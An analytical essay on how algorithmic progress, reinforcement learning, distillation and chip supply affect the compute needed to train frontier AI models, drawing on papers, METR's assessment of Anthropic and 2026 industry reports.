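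Even a 10% saving would take $50 million off a $500 million training run. But optimisers are unlikely to explain much of the gap in training compute between DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1, whereas mixtures of experts and better data plausibly can.

### Raising capability after pretraining

Reinforcement learning adds operations to training, but it saves compute when it improves a model more than the same number of operations would in a larger pretraining run.

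DeepSeek's R1, which started from the pretrained V3, is the best-documented case. DeepSeek reported in *Nature* in 2025 that the additional training took about 147,000 H800-hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour, around 5% of the cost of V3. An early version whose additional training used only reinforcement learning improved from about 16% to over 70% on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. Developers would not have expected a similar gain from a 5% longer pretraining run.

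Kaplan's article of December 2026 adds evidence from larger models. It compares two measurements. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and lower is better. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 0.904 means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 40%. The other measurement is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of an Epoch AI index that combines many capability tests. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the article, gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

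| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 are almost equally good at predicting text, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than all three but scores 12 points lower than o3, which had much more RL. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet similarly had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

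Ho and colleagues also rank o3 above GPT-4.5, with scores of 2.51 and 2.09 on their own scale. The best available models gained about 0.55 units a year on that scale, so o3's lead equaled about nine months of frontier progress, although OpenAI released o3 only two months after GPT-4.5.

These comparisons have problems. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) points out that the two companies measure loss on different text and that the AECI scores come from tests with different settings. Models like o3 also write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so part of their advantage comes from extra inference, which the developer pays for every time someone uses the model.

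The timing of recent AI progress is consistent with reinforcement learning (RL) playing an important role. Epoch AI reports in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast in the two years from April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup roughly coincided with the first reasoning models. Transformer reports that GPT-5, released in the summer of 2025, used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5.

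Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, nevertheless puts pretraining first, arguing in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that other methods mostly harness intelligence that pretraining has already produced. OpenAI's loss figures support both views, at different times. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period must have come from later stages of training. Since GPT-5.3, loss has fallen quickly again. Pachocki writes that OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics once the loss reached about 0.76, but, as thezvi objects, other parts of the training were improving at the same time.

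Reinforcement learning has improved models with little compute, but it has to start from a pretrained model. Either a larger run or better methods can lower the loss, and the published curves do not separate the two effects.

### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

Suppose a developer needs C₁ operations to reach some level of capability, and t years later another developer needs only C₂. The yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency is then

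(C₁ / C₂)^(1/t)

The formula can give unrealistic results when applied to a single pair of models. V3, released five months after Llama 3.1 405B, did at least as well with 11.6 times fewer operations, which implies a more than 300-fold improvement in efficiency per year. But much of that improvement had already happened by the time Meta started, and Meta had deliberately chosen a simple dense design to keep training stable.

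A cleaner method is to train models with the old and new techniques at several sizes and compare how much compute each needs for the same loss. The Muon experiments worked like this. It is expensive, covers one technique at a time, and can mislead when the models are small, because the benefit of many techniques grows with training compute, as Davidson (2026) notes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*

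Researchers therefore estimate the rate across the whole field by fitting trends to many published models. The best-known early estimate came in 2024, when Ho, Besiroglu and others analysed more than 200 results for language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. This is a gain of about 2.8-fold a year, usually rounded to three. The estimate covers only pretraining, so it excludes gains from RL.

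*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the later paper by Ho and colleagues, measures capability with benchmarks instead of loss. A single benchmark won't do for this, because weak models all score near zero and strong ones near 100%. The researchers combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, using the equation

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α determines how sharply scores rise with capability near that difficulty. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The researchers fitted C, D and α to all the scores at once, which placed models from different years on one scale, even models that had no benchmark in common.

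Using that scale, they estimated that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. Benchmark scores reflect RL and other late-stage training as well as pretraining, which probably explains much of the difference from the 2024 estimate.

However, a single number for a model doesn't show which tasks it is especially good at. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the equation predicts on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involves images. Errors in outsiders' estimates of training compute also affect the sixfold rate.

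### The higher rate for followers

A company trying to match an existing model has an easier job than the company that built it. It knows the goal is achievable, some of the methods have leaked or been published, and it can train on that model's outputs. The compute needed to catch up should therefore fall faster than the compute needed to advance the frontier.

One can estimate this rate by choosing a capability score and listing, in order of release, the models that reached it with less training compute than any before them. The slope of a line through those models gives the yearly gain in compute efficiency at that score. Using scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI's compute estimates for models from 2023 to 2025, the median gain across scores is about 16-fold a year, and a weighted average is 57-fold.

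A few inefficient models may inflate the result. xAI and Meta are widely thought to have used very large amounts of compute to make up for weak algorithms in Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B. When such a model is the first to reach a level, the next developer to reach it appears to have made a huge advance in efficiency.

Removing both models lowers the average only from 57-fold to 44-fold and leaves the median at 16-fold. A more serious problem is that the rate varies between levels from about twofold to about 30,000-fold a year. Grok 3 was the first model at the level with the highest rate, but without it the rate there is still around 3,000-fold, so something else must also be distorting that figure. The twofold rate is based on just two models, released five weeks apart.

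Several biases probably inflate the estimate. Developers increasingly tune their models for the benchmarks, test questions end up in training data, and newer models use more inference to get their scores. Missing compute estimates can also inflate it. For example, OpenAI's o1 would have been the first model at Grok 3's level and plausibly used less compute. If so, including it would lower the rate at that level. A rate well above threefold for followers seems likely, and ten- or twentyfold is plausible, but the 57-fold estimate is too unreliable to use for budgeting.

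### Chip generations in months of progress

These rates make it possible to express a chip's advantage as a length of time. The number of years that algorithmic progress takes to match a faster chip is

ln(speedup) / ln(yearly gain)

An H100 is about 3.2 times as fast as an A100 with 16-bit numbers. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for training sixfold a year, they take ln(3.2) / ln(6) = 0.65 years, or nearly eight months, to deliver the same saving. The next table shows the results for other chips and rates.

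| Yearly gain | Compute needed halves every | H100 to B200 (2.3 times) | A100 to H100 (3.2 times) | V100 to H100 (7.9 times) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 7.6 months | 9 months | 13 months | 23 months |
| 6-fold | 4.6 months | 5.5 months | 8 months | 14 months |
| 16-fold (followers) | 3 months | 3.6 months | 5 months | 9 months |

The H100 came out two years after the A100. In that time, a threefold annual improvement in algorithms would cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 9, and a sixfold annual improvement would cut it by a factor of 36. By either estimate, better methods have reduced the chip-hours needed faster than better chips have.

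The conversion slightly understates how far behind old chips are, because it ignores number formats. If a developer can get the sixfold speedup over the A100 that the H100 eventually reached in the GPT-3 benchmark, the A100 is a full year behind at the sixfold annual rate.

With training methods eight months newer, a developer using A100s can match what an H100 owner achieved eight months ago, with the same number of chips and in the same number of days. The H100 owner can adopt the new methods too. The followers' row applies only to levels that another company has already reached.

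### Anthropic's disclosure

Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Several used considerably less, according to IT之家. Radar Digital reports that Kaplan attributes this to rapid algorithmic progress.

The disclosure is broadly consistent with the sixfold rate. Grok 4 took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025. At that rate, a developer with methods one year newer should have been able to match it with about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But Anthropic's best models of 2026 are well ahead of Grok 4, so either the company's methods improved faster than sixfold or they were already better than xAI's. The second explanation is plausible because Grok 4 has a reputation for heavy use of compute.

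Anthropic has an interest in looking efficient. Co-founder McCandlish said he believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though he can't see their data. The company's advice to regulators is at least consistent with the disclosure. Anthropic once considered 10²⁶ FLOP a suitable starting point for regulating large developers. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ FLOP, and McCandlish said the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most other developers, IT之家 reports.

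Anthropic gave no compute figures for individual models, so outsiders don't know which ones exceeded 10²⁶, if any did, or by how much. It also didn't split the total between pretraining and RL, or disclose how much compute went into experiments and into generating training data. Outsiders can't calculate a yearly rate from the disclosure without a compute figure and a capability score for the same model.

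### METR's finding on training compute

A month earlier, an outside group had examined Anthropic's internal data. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks on the assessment, between mid-August and late October, and also interviewed employees. Since October 2025, the AECI scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

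METR attributed most of this acceleration to AI, which Anthropic's researchers use to help develop new models. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration.

METR ruled out only a change in the growth rate of training compute. Compute may still be growing as quickly as before and contributing as much to progress. If growth in compute supplied half of Anthropic's progress before October 2025, and it continued at the same pace with the same effect, it would still supply about a quarter of the new, faster progress. The additional progress would have to come from elsewhere, such as better algorithms or data.

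METR also cautioned that the acceleration might be limited to well-specified tasks, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. Benchmarks measure performance on these tasks best, and RL improves it most easily because RL needs a way to score each attempt.

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suggests a simpler cause. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced large-scale RL for reasoning. Anthropic's models showed no such change then, but their rate of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company sped up once, by a similar amount, so Anthropic may just have benefited from RL later. That would explain why the two speedups were similar in size without assuming that AI systems helped with the research, but not why Anthropic needed an extra year.

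METR concluded that training compute was not the cause of the acceleration, and its conclusion should carry a lot of weight because it had seen the internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Outsiders therefore can't verify METR's conclusion or tell how much of the acceleration came from RL.

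## Whether needing less compute means needing fewer advanced chips

When better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability, a developer can reach that capability with fewer chips, or with the same number of worse ones. The example run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take 579 days on 20,000 V100s. If algorithms improve sixfold in a year, a developer who starts a year later needs 8.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the same result, which would take 97 days on the same V100s.

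Methods that reduce the compute needed for a given capability are very useful to a developer who wants to match last year's frontier. They are much less useful to one who wants to lead, because competitors with better chips can use them too and will probably train a stronger model instead of reproducing the old one more cheaply. The methods therefore make advanced chips less important for reaching a fixed level of capability, but not necessarily for leading, because the frontier keeps moving.

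### Wider access and a moving frontier

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes an access effect from a performance effect. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more developers can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model, which helps all developers, including those with the largest budgets.

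Suppose a leader can use 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a training run, a follower can use a tenth of that, and algorithms improve sixfold a year for both. The table converts each run into the number of operations that today's methods would need for the same result.

| | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 5 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁴ |
| In one year | 3 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| In two years | 1.8 × 10²⁷ | 1.8 × 10²⁶ |

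The follower passes the leader's current level after about 15 months, but the leader is still ten times ahead by then. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If the leader's compute also grows at that rate while the follower's stays flat, the follower's lag grows from 15 months to 26 within a year. However, no known training run has used more compute than Grok 4's, so leaders may not have pulled away that fast recently.

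Pilz and colleagues count both better chips and better algorithms as efficiency gains. If chips improve about 1.4-fold a year, a dollar spent on training goes 8.4 times as far each year, and a developer who can't buy new chips still gets the sixfold gain from algorithms. Missing one year of chip progress is therefore a small handicap, but over five years the gap grows to a factor of 5.4.

Their argument is a conceptual model without data. They first assume that budgets stay constant and that everyone has the same methods, then relax these assumptions. In practice, leaders have raised their budgets faster than others and kept more of their methods secret. OpenAI described GPT-2's design and data in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023. They also assume that developers use only models they have trained themselves, which makes followers look worse off than they are. When Meta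 published the parameters of Llama 2, other companies got a capable model without using any training compute.

Followers can catch up completely if there is a ceiling on useful performance. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so nobody gains much from a bigger budget for that task.

### Whether the leader's advantage shrinks

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that language models in general are heading for something similar. They compare a developer who always spends $1,000 on training with one whose spending starts there and grows 3.6-fold a year. Both benefit from chips that improve 1.4-fold a year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold. The model then predicts pretraining loss (lower is better):

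Loss = 1.7 + 1,070 × C^(−0.155)

C is training compute, adjusted for better algorithms. No amount of compute brings the loss below 1.7, because text is partly unpredictable. Each tenfold increase in C removes 30% of the remaining loss above 1.7, so the gains keep getting smaller. The big spender's lead in loss grows to a peak of about 0.20 after 3.3 years. After ten years it has fallen to 0.09, even though the big spender by then pays about $340 million for a run.

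For the leader and follower in the table, the same formula gives a gap in loss of 0.048 today and 0.027 in two years, although the leader has ten times the compute throughout. The two papers' arithmetic is therefore broadly consistent, but their conclusions differ over whether a small difference in loss means a small difference in what a model can do.

OpenAI's figures suggest that it may not be. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and it scored ten points higher on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the same difference as between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI measures loss on different text, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but a gap of that size is hard to dismiss.

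Long tasks also magnify small differences in per-step accuracy. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task 37% of the time, while one that gets each step right 98% of the time completes it 13% of the time. *Meek Models* includes a version of this calculation and finds that the leader's advantage lasts longer when tasks have more steps.

The paper also lists cases it doesn't cover. Its formula describes models that imitate a fixed body of human text, but reinforcement learning can teach skills that the text doesn't contain. That exception has become rather large. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* attributes 18 months of improvement in OpenAI's models entirely to reinforcement learning and other late-stage training on a single pretrained model. Direct competition is another exception, because a slightly better model can win most of the time.

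The paper's evidence for convergence is stronger for the cost of running models than for the cost of training them. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens quickly closed most of the gap with the best model at any price. When Gundlach and his co-authors used parameter counts as a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap looked constant or growing, and they called the result inconclusive.

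I expect followers to catch up on tasks with a clear standard of "good enough", such as filtering messages or answering routine questions. The evidence that they will catch up is much weaker for long software projects or original research, where a better model can do things that a slightly worse one can't.

### Efficiency gains that appear only in large runs

Both arguments rest on the assumption that a new method saves the same share of compute on a small training run as on a large one. Ho and colleagues explain that if the savings depend on scale, the improvement at a given compute budget may be much larger when that budget is large. Developers with few chips would then benefit less from the same discoveries.

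Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this with small models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They started from an earlier estimate that pretraining became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to find out which inventions were responsible.

First they removed modern components from a small Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than half. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch to Transformers from an older design called an LSTM, made training 7.9 times as efficient. That is less than the 21.7 times they would have got by multiplying the individual gains, because some improvements partly overlap. Including published estimates for better data and other techniques still left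 the total gain under 100 times.

They then trained both designs at several sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The Transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold at one level of loss to 29-fold at a lower one. Extrapolating to the compute budgets of 2023, they attribute a 352-fold gain to the switch to Transformers. Another 3.7-fold gain comes from the discovery that developers had been making large models too big and training them on too little text, a mistake that wastes more compute as budgets grow. Smaller improvements bring the total to about 3,360-fold, and these two gains make up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

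The main objection is that the calculation extrapolates a long way. The largest Transformer took about 10¹⁷ FLOP, assuming a common ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter. The 2023 budget in the calculation is 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, more than 100,000 times as much, so a small error in the measured trend becomes a large error in the result. Researchers have also tuned large LSTMs much less than large Transformers. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the 22,000-fold figure, looked for this kind of scale dependence in published results and found very little.

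That paper relied on a mix of historical models, though, while the newer one compared designs under controlled conditions. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI takes seriously the possibility that a few scale-dependent changes produced much of the measured gain.

How much this hurts a follower depends on how far behind it is. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the gain from modern designs, measured against LSTMs, grows 63% a year as compute budgets grow about 4.1-fold a year. This implies that ten times the compute makes the gain about 2.2 times as large. A company with a tenth of the leader's compute therefore loses a little over half of a hundreds-fold gain. A university group training at 10¹⁶ FLOP may have seen only a 20-fold improvement over the whole period, less than it got from better hardware.

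This also weakens the argument of *Meek Models*, co-written by Gundlach, which assumes that the $1,000 developer gets the full 2.8-fold yearly improvement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites the scale-dependence research for rates of 1.5-fold a year for small runs and 2.5-fold at the frontier. With those rates in the *Meek Models* formula, the gap after ten years is 0.25 instead of 0.09. The gap still shrinks eventually, but much more slowly.

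Data may be the exception that favours small developers, because anyone can download public datasets. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, September 2026), Patel and Han combined a typical training recipe and a typical public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025. In runs of 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data improved efficiency 12-fold and better recipes only 3.7-fold. But they suspect that careful filtering helps small models most, and that newer recipes mainly helped by keeping very large runs from breaking down, which a small experiment can't measure.

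### Experiments as a bottleneck

Discovering efficient methods also takes chips. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pretraining techniques that Meta and DeepSeek used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the models they built on. For each technique, he estimated how much compute the original paper's experiments took and how fast the hardware used for them was.

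Developing these techniques often took very little compute. The experiments that introduced the Transformer used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on eight P100s, and a single H100 at 40% utilisation could repeat them in 28 hours. A quarter of the techniques needed almost no training compute, because they do the same mathematics more efficiently. Researchers limited to eight H100s could have developed about half of the techniques on the list. Barnett concluded that export controls on chips are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries.

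The main objection is that he counted only published successes. Papers rarely report the failed attempts that came before, or the later tests that persuaded a company to risk $100 million on a training run using the idea. The Transformer is a good example if the 352-fold estimate is roughly right, because inventing it took little compute but most of its value appeared in models larger than any its inventors trained. A laboratory with few chips could discover a similar design without realising how valuable it was.

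Among techniques that needed a meaningful amount of compute, the requirement also rose about 2.5-fold a year. If that trend continues, the typical new technique in 2028 would take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. Most universities could not obtain that much compute, but DeepSeek could, since it trained V3 on 2,048 H800s.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, asked whether companies can replace research compute with more researchers. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and fitted the equation

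ln(compute / staff) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

If wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute, companies use σ% more compute per employee. When σ is above 1, people and compute are substitutes, so researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. When σ is near zero, adding more of one helps very little without more of the other.

The first version of the analysis gave a σ of 2.58. The second assumed that useful experiments must grow along with frontier models, and measured compute by the number of near-frontier runs it could support. This version gave a σ of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The two versions therefore support opposite conclusions.

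The data are not enough to determine which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, which weakens the second version most. Both also co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which calls these findings inconclusive.

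*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes the bottleneck exists and models its effect on METR's time horizon, the length of software task, measured in human working time, that an AI agent completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while OpenAI's R&D compute also grew at a steady rate. In the model, capability depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and algorithms improve only through experiments. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

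They applied this to OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows after about 2028. Agents that succeed at month-long tasks 50% of the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For agents that succeed 80% of the time, the delay would be seven years.

The model assumes a causal link that a sceptic would want it to prove, since two quantities that both grew steadily for six years could have done so for separate reasons. Including human researchers' contribution reduces the slowdown only slightly, from 50% to about 45%, but the model leaves out AI systems that do research. METR's later findings at Anthropic fit the model poorly because progress there nearly doubled in speed without faster growth in training compute, though growth in compute for experiments could still have contributed.

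AI systems that do research also need chips. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Even if fewer experiments were needed, designing them would now use compute too.

I think a chip shortage slows a leader's research but doesn't stop it, and nobody has measured by how much. A shortage matters less to a follower, which can wait for others to run the expensive experiments and then copy what worked.

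### Distillation

A follower can also copy from the finished model through distillation, which means training a smaller model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). The developer sends the teacher many questions and trains the student to produce similar answers. If the developer has access to the teacher's parameters, it can also train the student on the probability the teacher assigns to every possible next token, which carries more information than the chosen token alone.

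Distillation saves the most compute on reasoning and other skills that the teacher model learned through reinforcement learning. The teacher's developer had to run huge numbers of failed attempts to find solutions that worked, whereas the student is trained mostly on finished solutions.

Suppose a student with 37 billion active parameters, like DeepSeek-V3, trains on 10 billion tokens of the teacher's answers. This takes 2.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a thousandth of V3's pretraining. If the teacher's owner charges $10 per million tokens, the answers cost $100,000. The student still has to start from a decent pretrained model, but several companies release such models for free.

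Distillation requires a teacher, a frontier model that somebody had to train, probably on a large number of advanced chips. The student will generally be weaker than its teacher outside the skills it practised. A developer that depends on distillation can follow the frontier closely, but once it catches up it has no better model to copy. Unless the teacher's owner has published the parameters, it can also limit access or try to block customers who collect answers in bulk.

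Distillation may also explain why cheap models have improved so quickly. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes to distillation most of the gain in the efficiency of running models, which is about threefold a year. If that is right, the gap between cheap and expensive models in *Meek Models* is narrowing partly because cheap models are distilled from expensive ones. The narrowing gap shows that capabilities spread quickly, but not that developers would have reached them without large training runs.

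### What companies' demand for chips shows

In 2026, companies wanted far more chips than they could get, which suggests that efficiency had not made chips less important. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) reported in May that five large technology companies planned to invest almost $700 billion that year, mostly in AI infrastructure, and that chips had replaced electricity as the tightest limit.

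The shortage began in the factories. TSMC's 3 nm production lines, which make Rubin and Google's newest TPUs, ran at about 70% of capacity in early 2025 and around 100% by the end of the year. High-bandwidth memory was also scarce, partly because it takes three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary memory.

CNAS wants tighter limits on chip sales to China, and much of its evidence consists of statements by executives who benefit when investors believe that demand is strong. But rental prices also indicate strong demand. An H100 cost more to rent in the spring of 2026 than it had several years earlier, even though the chip was by then two generations old.

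That price is also the best evidence that companies needed more chips of any kind, not only the newest. If only the newest chips were good enough, H100s would have become cheaper as their owners replaced them. Meta also decided to keep some older data centres running longer because it couldn't get new servers fast enough.

When factories can produce only a limited number of dies, chips that do more work per die become more valuable. The B200 has little advantage in 16-bit training, because each of its two dies is barely faster than an H100, but it produced nearly three times as many tokens per die when running gpt-oss. NVIDIA seems to have reasoned similarly in March 2026, when uncertainty about Chinese orders led it to move TSMC capacity from the older H200 to Rubin.

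Much of the new demand came from customers. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in four months, so unless the compute behind each dollar of sales fell by more than two-thirds, the company needed more chips to serve its users. It tightened usage limits at peak hours instead. Efficiency probably added to demand. If the cost of a task halves, total spending on compute still rises when customers run more than twice as many tasks. CNAS says that use has grown faster than efficiency.

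Customers were only part of the cause, because Anthropic spent most of its compute budget in the first half of 2026 on training, research and its own use of Claude. It could have lifted the limits by doing less research, but evidently thought the research was worth more. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company's most intense internal discussions were about how to divide compute among its teams.

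The shortage is therefore weak evidence about what it takes to train one frontier model. Final runs use only a small part of these companies' compute, so the companies could all be short of chips even if each run needed a tenth as much compute. The shortage is better evidence about what it takes to compete as a leading AI company, which also has to run thousands of experiments and serve millions of users.

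The shortage affected followers much less, provided they could get chips at all. Between November 2025 and April 2026, the contract price of an H100 rose by about 40%. If algorithms improved at a sixfold yearly rate over those five months, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability fell by more than half, so the cost of reaching that level still fell by about a third.
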